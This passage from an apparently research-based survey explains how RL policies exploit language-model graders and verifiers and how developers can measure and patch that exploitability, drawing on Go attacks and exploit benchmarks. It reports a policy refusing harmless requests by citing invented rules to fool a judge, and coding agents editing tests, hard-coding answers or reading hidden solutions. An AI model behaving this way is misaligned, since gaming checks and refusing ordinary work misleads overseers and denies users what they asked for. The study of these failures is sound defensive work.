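The pattern from 2022 recurred with every non-reasoning grader. Most policies reached the top score of 9 from their grader while their gold scores fell. Larger graders delayed the fall, and KL penalties did not prevent it. But with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning graders, the gold score rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. From the curves alone, reasoning graders would seem to have solved the problem.

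Liu and colleagues then read the answers. The Llama policy had learned to refuse harmless requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits. Consistently across the 100 examples they inspected, its responses cited an invented platform rule forbidding the request, inserted a marker suggesting that the answer had ended, and added a favourable assessment of the refusal. In the one example published in full, the gold judge's reasoning treated the invented rule as genuine and the refusal as correct, and the judge gave a score of 9.

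The gold judge already had instructions to mark down answers written to manipulate the score. The researchers tried several rewordings of those instructions, including some aimed at this exact pattern, but the judge still missed it.

The trick also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model instead of scoring them singly. The prompts also differ from those in the training run. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning grader that compared pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to o3 on both. It had learned related tricks, including inventing extra requirements that its own answer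 met. The policies built on the two Qwen models did not do as well on the benchmark.

A further experiment suggests why the gold score fell with one kind of grader and rose with the other. Liu and colleagues trained reasoning graders by reinforcement learning alone, without showing them the gold judge's reasoning. Agreement was still 85.1 and 86.0, but policies trained against these graders scored well with the graders and not with the gold judge. Graders that learned to copy the gold judge's reasoning seem to have copied some of its weaknesses too. The closer a grader is to the gold judge, the fewer mistakes it has of its own, so an exploit that works on the grader is more likely to work on the gold judge. The experiments fit this explanation but do not test it directly.

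The same thing can happen in the earlier example with four kinds of answer. If the gold reward also gives garbled answers 0.95, a policy that switches from honest to garbled answers raises its gold score from 0.7 to 0.95 while its true reward falls from 0.7 to zero. A falling gold score is therefore better evidence than a rising one. If it falls while the grader's score rises, at least one of the two is wrong about the new answers, but if both rise, the policy may have improved or may have found answers that both score too high.

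### What an exact true reward reveals

A policy can't fool an exact rule used in place of the gold judge, but such rules exist only for narrow tasks. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses programs that allow or block requests, as access controls do. Each program reads ten features of a request, such as the user's role and the tool involved. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the researchers could compute every decision and every minimal reason for it. A minimal reason is a set of features that is enough to settle the decision whatever the other features are, but would not be enough if any one were removed.

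The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, had to explain decisions by citing features. Its true reward was $2PR/(P+R)$, minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Precision $P$ is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall $R$ is the share of the best-matching minimal reason that the policy cited.

The researchers damaged the exact verifier in seven ways and trained the policy against each version for 150 steps. The undamaged verifier also scored every answer, but its scores did not affect training. The table shows each verifier's own score at the end of training and the true reward on 96 held-out cases. The policy started at a true reward of 0.731. Where a cell has two numbers, they come from runs with different random seeds.

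| Training verifier | Fault | Verifier's own score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | None | 0.932, 0.887 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Checks that the cited features settle the decision | 1.000, 0.988 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores needless features | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| Noise | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.515, 0.346 | 0.678, 0.648 |
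| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.961, 0.975 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the program's rules | 0.619, 0.458 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Uses a language model to read which features the answer cites | 1.000 | 0.865 |

The verifier's own score is almost useless for judging the true reward. Policies with a perfect score had true rewards from 0.667 to 0.865, and one of the best policies scored only 0.458. The verifier with outdated rules was too harsh, but it still ranked answers in nearly the right order. That was enough for training because the algorithm compares answers within a group.

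Under the sufficiency verifier, the policy learned to cite almost everything. One answer from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so the formula gives it about 0.55 before penalties, while the sufficiency verifier does not penalize the extra citations. The answers did not get longer as the number of citations grew, so a length check would have missed the problem.

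The step-by-step record also makes it possible to tell exploitation from a lack of learning. Under the outcome-only verifier, every answer in the group got the same score in 137 of the 150 steps, so the policy learned nothing from those steps. That is enough to explain why the true reward stayed near its starting value, even without an exploit.

Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict which verifiers would do harm before training. They built pairs of explanations with known true rewards and measured how often a verifier scored the worse one higher, counting ties as half. This error rate was 0.208 for the sufficiency verifier and 0.504, no better than chance, for the outcome-only verifier. At the same error rate, verifiers that overrated answers did more harm than those that underrated them.

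How much damage to expect is still unclear. In the original runs, the policy's true reward averaged 0.218 lower with the sufficiency verifier than with the exact rule. In ten replication runs with other software and settings, the loss ranged from only 0.017 to 0.096, and the researchers could not explain why it was smaller. The good result for the language-model judge comes from a single run in which the judge only had to read off the cited features. That is much easier than assessing an essay, so the result doesn't contradict what Liu and colleagues found.

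An exact score can also mislead if its formula leaves out something that matters. On real access policies that the models had never seen, the trained policy with the citing habit had the highest average on the combined measure (0.779), even though its precision (0.702) was tied for the lowest. The average hid this fault, which the exact rule had exposed during training.

### Judges the policy never met

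The obvious response to a fooled gold judge is to use several judges that had no part in training. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) propose a simple version of this in *No Free Checker*, a survey of verifiers for robots. At each checkpoint, developers would give the attempts that the training verifier passed to a panel of unseen verifiers and report the share that the panel rejects. Wan and colleagues have not run this test. Developers would also need to measure the share for the untrained policy as a baseline, because the panel will reject some of its passed attempts too.

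How much a panel adds depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges each miss 10% of exploits, independently. If one rejection is enough to flag an answer, the panel catches 99.9% of exploits. A majority vote catches 97.2%, and a rule that requires all three to reject, like the one in the exploitation rate, catches 72.9%. If all three miss the same 10%, every rule catches 90%, the same as a single judge.

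There is some evidence that judges share mistakes. GPT-4.1 had no part in training the policies that did so well on Arena-Hard. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) cites experiments by Zhou in which Qwen3 policies were trained on school maths problems, using judges that had no reference answers. The judges passed more and more answers while accuracy stayed flat, and the errors carried over to judges from other model families. Zhou could see this only because the problems had known answers. A panel of judges from different companies is still better than one judge, but its agreement is weaker evidence than the number of judges suggests.

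### Reading the answers

Human readers caught what gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 missed. Reading a hundred answers was plenty, because an exploit that appears in most of a policy's answers is easy to find this way. Rarer exploits are harder to find. If one appears in 3% of answers, a random sample of 100 has about a 5% chance of missing it entirely.

Readers are more likely to find problems if they look at the criteria that a verifier has newly credited and at answers from before and after a sudden jump in score, such as the one that Liu and colleagues saw after 700 to 1,000 steps.

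People can be fooled too. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A reader without medical training would probably notice a bizarre refusal but could easily miss a false claim in a long, confident medical answer. Mahmoud and colleagues found that members of their panel agreed with expert graders about as well as experts agree with one another. This supports the panel's judgments on ordinary answers, but the panel could still make a mistake that a policy has learned to provoke.

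### Choosing a checkpoint without spending the gold reward

A gold reward can lose its independence if developers use it to choose a checkpoint, even if the policy never trains on it. Suppose developers save 20 checkpoints, all with a true reward of 0.70, and estimate each one's gold score with a random error of about 0.02. The highest score will be about 0.74 on average, although that checkpoint is no better than the rest. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts removes this bias.

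Fresh prompts do not help if the gold judge has a weakness. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with reasoning graders, picking the checkpoint with the highest gold score would favour the end of training, when the Llama policy was refusing harmless requests. Selecting checkpoints this way would add to the exploitation of the judge's weakness.

Developers still need a way to decide when to stop training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the training verifier's score always peaked at or next to the last checkpoint, even when the panel's score had peaked much earlier. The researchers found a substitute for the panel that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they compare the probability the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to answer as if it had the rubric. Within each of the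 four main runs, this measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak.

Developers could use that signal to choose a checkpoint and reserve the panel for a final test. But the evidence comes from one run per setting, and a signal based on the rubric cannot detect what the rubric omits.

Co-training makes it harder to keep a gold reward independent of the grader. Each time developers use the gold reward to find an exploit and patch the grader, the grader moves closer to the gold reward, and a growing share of the remaining exploits get high scores from both. After several rounds, a small gap between their scores may mean only that the grader imitates the gold reward. A final test therefore needs a different judge, or a set of human readers, whose verdicts have not guided any of the patches.

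## How can one measure how exploitable a grader still is?

A gold reward scores only the answers that a policy gives, so it cannot reveal a flaw in the grader that none of those answers trigger. Finding such a flaw requires an opponent that searches for it. Game theorists measure a strategy's exploitability by how much the best possible opponent could win against it. The same measure works for graders if winning is defined differently.

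### Best responses in a game

Suppose player $i$ follows policy $\pi_i$, the other players follow $\pi_{-i}$, and $u_i$ is player $i$'s average payoff. Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019), in *OpenSpiel*, a software library for research on games, define a best response as a policy with the highest payoff against the other players' current policies:

$$BR(\pi_{-i})=\arg\max_{\pi_i'}u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}).$$

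If $b_i$ is a best response, the gain from switching to it is $\delta_i$. NashConv adds up these gains over all players. For a two-player game with a constant total payoff, exploitability is their average:

$$\delta_i(\pi)=u_i(b_i,\pi_{-i})-u_i(\pi),\qquad \text{NashConv}(\pi)=\sum_i\delta_i(\pi),\qquad \text{Exploitability}(\pi)=\frac{\text{NashConv}(\pi)}{2}.$$

Both measures are zero at an equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, NashConv equals the duality gap used for GANs. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) uses NashConv to measure its players' distance from equilibrium.

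A rock-paper-scissors player might choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

| Reply | Against rock (1/2) | Against paper (1/4) | Against scissors (1/4) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The best response is to play paper every time, which gains 0.25 per game. If both players favored rock this much, each could gain 0.25 by switching to paper, so NashConv would be 0.5 and exploitability 0.25. When only one player's strategy is being tested, the relevant number is how much a best response wins against it above the value of the game, which is zero for rock-paper-scissors.

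A strong opponent does not necessarily expose a player's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who chooses each move a third of the time is unexploitable but averages zero against a player who favors rock, so thousands of games between them would not reveal the weakness. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, found something similar in Leduc poker, a small game used in research. Against a weak opponent, a player very close to equilibrium won only about 30% of what a best response could have won.

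### Training an attacker instead

Rock-paper-scissors has only three replies to try, but in a larger game, computing an exact best response means going through every position the game can reach. Timbers and colleagues call this barely feasible for a form of poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points and intractable for Go, which has about $10^{170}$. Language is no easier, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens.

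Exploitability can be estimated by training an attacker. If one player's policy stays fixed, beating it becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. In a method called approximate best response, a neural network guides a search through possible moves, and the search uses the fixed player's own policy to predict its replies. The attacker's winnings are a lower bound on those of a best response, since a best response does at least as well as any other policy.

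Timbers and colleagues checked the method in a case where they knew the exact answer. Against a trained player in Leduc poker, it gave a NashConv of 4.46, or 93% of the true 4.78. They also tried it on simple fixed strategies in a larger poker game and compared it with local best response, an older method that combines a shallow search with a poker rule of thumb.

| Fixed strategy | Exact NashConv | Share found by trained attacker | Share found by local best response |
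|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 69% | 99.1% |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Local best response assumes that its opponent always calls, which is true of one of these strategies, but it searches too few steps ahead to fully exploit random play. Both figures are lower bounds, so the higher one is closer to the exact value. In every row, the higher figure is about 99% or more of that value.

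A failed attack is harder to interpret. In chess, the attacker beat an early version of a program modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, but not versions with at least twice as much training. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker never won a game against these later versions and so had nothing to learn from. Even with search, the program could not beat the stronger settings of Stockfish, a well-known chess engine, so a better attacker would probably have succeeded.

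### What counts as a successful attack on a grader

To measure how exploitable a grader is, developers freeze it and train a new attacker to score as high as possible. The game is not zero-sum, so the attacker can score higher without anyone else losing. A higher score therefore counts against the grader only if the true reward falls, or if the gold reward falls when the true one is unavailable.

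Even in games, the result can depend on who scores the game. When Timbers and colleagues attacked a Go program, their attacker won by exploiting how the program handled scoring at the end of the game. Human players would have removed the dead stones and counted the same games as wins for the program.

The largest hidden loss $L$, defined earlier, already includes the right condition. It is the most true reward that could be lost by switching to another policy that the grader scores at least as high. A set $A$ of trained attackers gives an estimate of it:

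$$\hat L(\pi)=\max_{a\in A\cup\{\pi\},\ G(a)\ge G(\pi)}\left[R(\pi)-R(a)\right].$$

As before, $G$ is the grader's average score and $R$ is the average true reward. The estimate can't exceed $L$ as long as the attackers belong to the class of policies that $L$ covers. If a gold reward replaces $R$, the estimate is no longer strictly a lower bound on $L$. It will be too low if an attacker also fools the gold judge, and it can be too high if the judge scores good answers too low.

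In the example with four kinds of answer, the developers have fixed padding and flattery. The policy gives honest answers worth 0.7, but garbled answers still score 0.95. Suppose a rare fifth kind, an excellent answer, is worth 0.9 and scores 0.9. Three attackers might end up as follows.

| What the attacker learns to write | Proxy reward | True reward | Gain in proxy reward | Loss of true reward |
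|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Excellent answers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Garbled answers | 0.95 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.7 |

The estimate from all three attackers is 0.7, which equals the true hidden loss. Without the attacker that learned to write garbled answers, the estimate would be zero.

The result the developers get could easily depend on which model the attacker starts from. An attacker that starts as a copy of the policy will probably miss the exploit because it so rarely writes a garbled answer. One that starts from a different model, which garbles one answer in a thousand, is almost certain to write at least one garbled answer within 10,000 samples.

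If the developers then patch the grader to score garbled answers at zero, the best response is to write excellent answers. Switching to them would raise the proxy reward by 0.2, so by the usual game-theory definition the policy is still 0.2 short of a best response to the grader. But the hidden loss is zero, because the grader is correctly rewarding better work.

An attacker trained only on the proxy reward shows roughly what would happen if someone used the frozen grader to train a new policy. It can miss exploits that only tie with good answers, as would happen if garbled and good answers both scored 0.7. To find these exploits, developers can reward the attacker for the difference between its proxy and gold scores, provided its proxy score is at least as high as the policy's. A garbled answer with a gold score of 0 would then get a reward of 0.7, while an honest or excellent answer whose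 two scores match would get none. This reward also favors good answers that the gold judge underrates, so a different judge, or people, should decide whether the attacker's successes are real.

### Superhuman Go programs and their attackers

Some of the most thorough experiments with trained attackers have used the game of Go. The rules determine who wins, so experimenters don't need a gold reward, and the best programs play far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They could run its neural network on any position but did not use its weights.

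Their attacker started from random weights and learned only from its own moves in games against a frozen KataGo. A beginner that loses every game to an expert has little to learn from, which seems to have happened in the chess experiment. So the researchers first trained the attacker against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the attacker took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers patched KataGo with a rule against passing while it could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

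Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a completely different exploit. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program when KataGo played without search. It still won 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move (roughly, the number of positions it examines), a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Against the unpatched program, the attacker won 72% of 50 games even when KataGo used ten million visits per move.

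Human amateurs beat the attacker that defeated KataGo, so it won by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo, not by being better at Go. For a grader, checking the gold reward similarly helps distinguish exploitation from real improvement. KataGo's own confidence gave little warning, since it typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring of stones.

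In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the ring attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. One was nine rounds of co-training, in which the program trained against the latest attacker and a new attacker then trained against the program. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which some suspected of evaluating groups of stones too locally, with a vision transformer. The table gives each attacker's training compute, including that of any earlier attacker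 it started from, as a share of the program's.

| Program | Attacker | Relative compute | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 13% | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 13% | 4,096; 65,536 | 65%; 27% |
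| December 2023, trained on ring positions | New attack | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 9% | 4,096; 65,536 | 75%; 56% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 26% | 4,096; 65,536 | 59%; 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 5% | 512; 4,096 | 81%; 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

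The new attack on the December 2023 version got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, then used a rule against repeating positions to stop it from recovering. Almost all the other successful attacks used variants of the ring instead. A human can learn to defend against the ring from a short explanation, but the programs' defences did not carry over well from one shape of ring to another.

Over the nine rounds, the program quickly learned to beat each new attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and its final version beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. But the last attacker, which had more training than the others, won 59% of games against that version at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate attacker, starting from an early checkpoint of the original attacker that had not yet learned the ring attack. This separate attacker never played the intermediate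 versions of the program, but it too learned a ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits.

In rounds five, six and eight of the nine, the attackers did relatively poorly against the versions they trained on, so anyone who stopped at one of those rounds might have concluded that those versions were robust. But the last attacker beat every version from every round, even when the versions searched heavily. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had probably got stuck during training.

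The vision transformer result is less striking than the others because the attacker had used more total compute than the program, mostly in the original attack on KataGo. Still, it suggests that convolutional networks did not cause the weakness.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines transformer and convolutional components in a design that lowered the ring attacker's average success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. The paper leaves other attack strategies to future work, so it is unclear how the design would fare against them. KataGo had also looked almost immune to the original attack until Wang and colleagues retrained the attacker.

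These win rates come from programs that learned Go mostly by playing themselves, so they are a poor guide to how often an attack on a language-model grader would succeed. They are better evidence about testing, because testing against old attackers repeatedly made a patched program look much safer than it was.

### A protocol for graders

Developers could test a grader as follows.

1. Freeze the grader, including its prompt, rubric and tools, and record the current policy's proxy and gold scores.
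2. Plant known exploits in copies of the grader and check that the attackers can find them.
3. Train several attackers against the real grader, using different starting models and random seeds and including some models more capable than the policy.
4. At intervals, have a gold judge that played no part in training score a sample of each attacker's answers.
5. Plot the attack success rate and the loss of gold reward against the compute each attacker has used.

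The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attacker gets a high proxy score for an answer with a low gold reward. Developers should fix the thresholds for "high" and "low" in advance. In the four-answer example, a success might be an answer that scores at least 0.7 with the grader and at most 0.5 with the gold judge.

Using different starting models matters in real experiments too. Only one of the two models in Egashira and colleagues' "python" experiment found the exploit, so a test that used only the other as the attacker would not have revealed that the checker was badly broken. More capable attackers are also useful because developers may later use the same grader to train a more capable policy.

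Attackers should also differ in how they search. Reinforcement learning tends to settle on one exploit that earns reward rather than find others. Developers can block that exploit in a copy of the grader and attack again, as Wang and colleagues did after the passing trick. They can also use methods that do not train an attacker. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which searches directly for situations that a game-playing agent handles badly and works with any type of agent.

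Deliberately planting exploits in a grader helps developers interpret an attack that finds nothing. One simple plant is a rule that gives full marks to any answer containing a particular odd phrase. If a single attack run finds this plant 60% of the time, the chance that five independent runs all miss it is $0.4^5$, or about 1%. If five runs against the real grader find no exploit, that is good evidence that it has none as easy to find as the plant. It is not evidence about harder exploits, so the plants should vary in difficulty, and some should resemble exploits that earlier policies found on their own. If the attackers miss most of the plants, their failure to find an exploit in the real grader is very weak evidence that it is robust.

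Plotting success against compute shows how much compute an attack needs, which a single success rate does not. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, because a best response beats both every time. The programs differ in how much training it takes to find the winning strategy. Tseng and colleagues define a program's training-compute robustness as the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games. Experiments can only give an upper limit, since an attack that needs less compute may exist. For a grader, the equivalent might be the least compute needed to reach an attack success rate of 50%.

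A grader can still be exploitable when an attacker's win rate levels off near zero. Against the program from the nine rounds, the separately trained attacker levelled off after 1,401 GPU-days with a win rate of only 4% at a search level of 4,096 visits. The attacker from the last round, which had used 7,337 GPU-days in total counting all the attackers before it, won 59%.

Attacking a grader can also take far more compute than patching it. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the program to resist them. Developers without enough compute to do that every round could run short attacks between patches and save the full set for the grader they intend to keep. They should then report the limits of any clean result, for example that no attacker using up to a fifth of the policy's training compute lowered the gold reward by more than 0.05, and that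 the same attackers found nine of the ten planted exploits.

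## What can a fixed collection of known exploits tell us, and how does it wear out?

Checking whether a patched grader still rewards known exploits takes far less compute than training new attackers, because the grader only has to rescore saved answers.

An exploit regression suite applies the idea of software regression tests to a grader. When developers fix a bug, they write a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code, then rerun it after every later change. Each entry in an exploit suite holds a prompt or environment, an answer that exploited an earlier version of the grader, a matched honest answer, and the verdict the grader should give for each answer.

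Without the honest answers, a grader could pass the test by rejecting every answer. Developers should therefore report both the share of exploiting answers that the grader accepts and the share of honest answers that it rejects. Suppose a grader accepts 60 of 200 exploiting answers (30%) and rejects 8 of 200 honest ones (4%). If a patch changes these rates to 2% and 25%, the grader has probably learned to penalize something that honest answers share with the exploits, such as length.

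A grader that rejects all 200 exploits may still accept others, because the 200 are only the ones that some earlier policy happened to find and someone happened to notice. Accepting none of them would put the true acceptance rate below about 1.5% with 95% confidence only if they were a random sample of all the exploits that exist.

### How existing collections decide that an exploit occurred

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) is the published collection closest to a regression suite for graders. It starts from RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher. It then alters the prompts and answers in 28 ways that should not change the ranking, such as paraphrasing them, adding typos or putting quotation marks around them. If the reward model then prefers the worse answer, it has made a mistake, and nobody has to judge the answers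 again.

Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models and found them all brittle, with some alterations pushing accuracy below chance. In RewardBench's maths problems, the right answer always gives its result in a box and the wrong answer always gives it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could cut accuracy from over 95% to 73%. These alterations come from templates and standard tools, and Wu and colleagues expect attacks trained against a particular reward model to do more damage.

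The other collections test policies by putting them in an environment with a weakness and recording whether they exploit it. This requires a way to tell an exploit from an honest attempt. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes honest success impossible. It alters the tests for 103 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 software repairs from SWE-bench so that they contradict the written specification. Each task has one version in which a single test expects the wrong output and another in which two tests contradict each other. The instructions tell the policy to put the specification first, so any pass counts as an exploit.

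GPT-5 passed 76% of the repairs with one wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong test. Some policies edited the tests, some redefined equality so that a value matched anything, and some counted how often a test called a function and changed the output accordingly. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5's pass rate was 92% under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one.

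*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes cheating when no honest solution exists from cheating when one does. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tested three commercial coding agents on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, most of which have honest solutions. To detect cheating, they kept up to ten tests per problem hidden, watched for edits to the test files and had language models judge the code. People then reviewed the flagged cases. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, the agents hard-coded answers at most 2.1% of the time. On the nine problems where the tests were wrong or rejected valid answers, the rates were 22% to 44%.

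The hidden tests were a mediocre detector. Of the 14 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, seven were exploits, three were crude heuristics, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three other heuristics passed every test. GPT-5 did better as a judge, with one false alarm and no known misses on the clear problems, but the whole sample had only 12 confirmed cases.

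*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applied hidden tests to 30 larger projects, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, the hidden tests combine features, and the measure is the gap between the two pass rates. One policy wrote a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of stored outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. A database with no such trick passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its features failed when combined. A large gap therefore shows that the visible tests overstate quality, but doesn't show that the policy cheated. A small gap doesn't prove that the program is correct, since the hidden tests are also a finite set.

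### Planting the exploits

Designers can avoid much of this uncertainty by planting the exploits themselves. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) call an environment hack-verifiable if it contains exploits chosen by the designer and a program can detect every use of them. They built 21 text games with four kinds of planted exploit: a file containing the solution, a bug in the game's code, a file that reveals the opponent's instructions, and a file that lets the player add to those instructions.

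Twelve models used a planted exploit in 8.5% to 28.5% of runs, averaged over the four kinds of exploit. A model's rate on one kind poorly predicted its rate on another. GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but tampered with them in only 5.7%.

In August 2026, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the method to more realistic work. It took the 89 tasks of Terminal Bench 2.1, a benchmark of coding and command-line work, and added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests. File monitors log any access to these files. The table gives the share of tasks on which each model opened the planted files under three of the study's five prompts.

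| Model | No warning | General warning not to hack | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The middle column is the most realistic, since developers can always ask a policy not to hack but cannot name an exploit they don't know about. All these rates are lower bounds on reward hacking, because the monitors miss any exploit that doesn't touch the planted files. But opening a file is not always an attempt to deceive. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests and then said so in its final report.

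When Roth and colleagues ran four of these models on the older collections, the models exploited 78–100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks they tried and at most 2% of the EvilGenie ones. Results so close to the extremes no longer distinguish well between models. Which models were worst also depended on the collection. Of the four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

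Exploitation rates like these describe only the policies. To test the grader, developers have to save the exploiting runs and use it to score them again.

### How a suite wears out

A suite is saturated when a grader makes almost no errors on it but still has exploitable flaws. This can happen when the suite's entries end up in the grader's training data. The risk is high in co-training, because developers naturally retrain the grader on the same answers they save as tests.

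The evidence for this is indirect. Wu and colleagues suspect that reward models have partly overfitted to RewardBench. In their experiments, the reward model with the highest accuracy on the original items lost first place after 18 of the 28 alterations. Overfitting could explain this, but so could ordinary brittleness. None of these benchmark papers compares a grader's errors on suite entries it was trained on with its errors on fresh ones. Reward models could also become overfitted to reWordBench, since *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) already uses it to compare training methods.

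A patch can also block the recorded version of an exploit but miss its variants. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, found this while repairing a task from SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software repairs. A policy had read protected material from the project's history in Git, a program that stores old versions of code. After the patch, replaying the recorded commands no longer worked, so a regression suite would have counted the exploit as fixed. But in one of seven fresh attempts, a policy read the protected material from a copy left elsewhere on the system. After the researchers removed the copy, no further attempt reached the material, and one solved the task honestly.

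This is a single case among three repairs, though KataGo's developers had the same trouble when attackers returned with rings of a slightly different shape. Patches don't always fail this way. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores by minimizing

$$(r(x,y)-s)^2+\alpha\,(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y))^2,$$

where $r$ is the model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $s$ is the correct score, $\tilde y$ is a paraphrase of $y$, and $\alpha$ sets how much consistency matters. The model trained only on paraphrases, but it also became more robust to the other alterations. On chat prompts, the accuracy lost to those alterations shrank from 15.9 percentage points to 8.3, and on reasoning problems from 21.9 to 16.6. Accuracy on the original chat items fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. A patch that makes a grader less sensitive to wording in general seems to carry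 over better than one that blocks a particular trick, at least when nobody is adapting the trick to the patched grader.

New policies can also find exploits that earlier ones didn't. Luo and colleagues audited 3,810 runs that had passed their benchmarks' tests, looking for evidence of deliberate exploitation. Claude Opus 4.7 and the newer Claude Fable 5 passed 49 of the same SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Fable 5 alone exploited 25 of these, and Opus 4.7 alone exploited one. GPT-5.1 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol both passed 104 tasks, of which GPT-5.6 Sol alone exploited 70 and GPT-5.1 alone exploited one. A suite built from the older models' exploits would have missed most of what the newer ones did.

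The trend then reversed. Claude Fable 5.1 exploited 11% of the tasks in its comparison, and GPT-6 Astra exploited none. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the drop to better alignment, because the sets of runs differed in their access to Git history and the internet. That difference could also have contributed to the earlier rise.

Their data are stronger evidence that newer policies use known kinds of exploit in new places than that they invent new kinds. Most of the exploits involved looking up a reference solution, usually in Git history, and new cases largely fitted the researchers' existing categories. The clearest example of a new kind is still the ring attack on KataGo.

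### Keeping a suite useful

Developers can keep some exploits out of the patching process and use them to test the grader. They should split the suite by family, meaning a group of exploits that work for the same reason. If they split it by entry, half of the flattering answers could go into the grader's training data and half into the test, and a grader that had only learned to recognize some stock compliments would do well on both.

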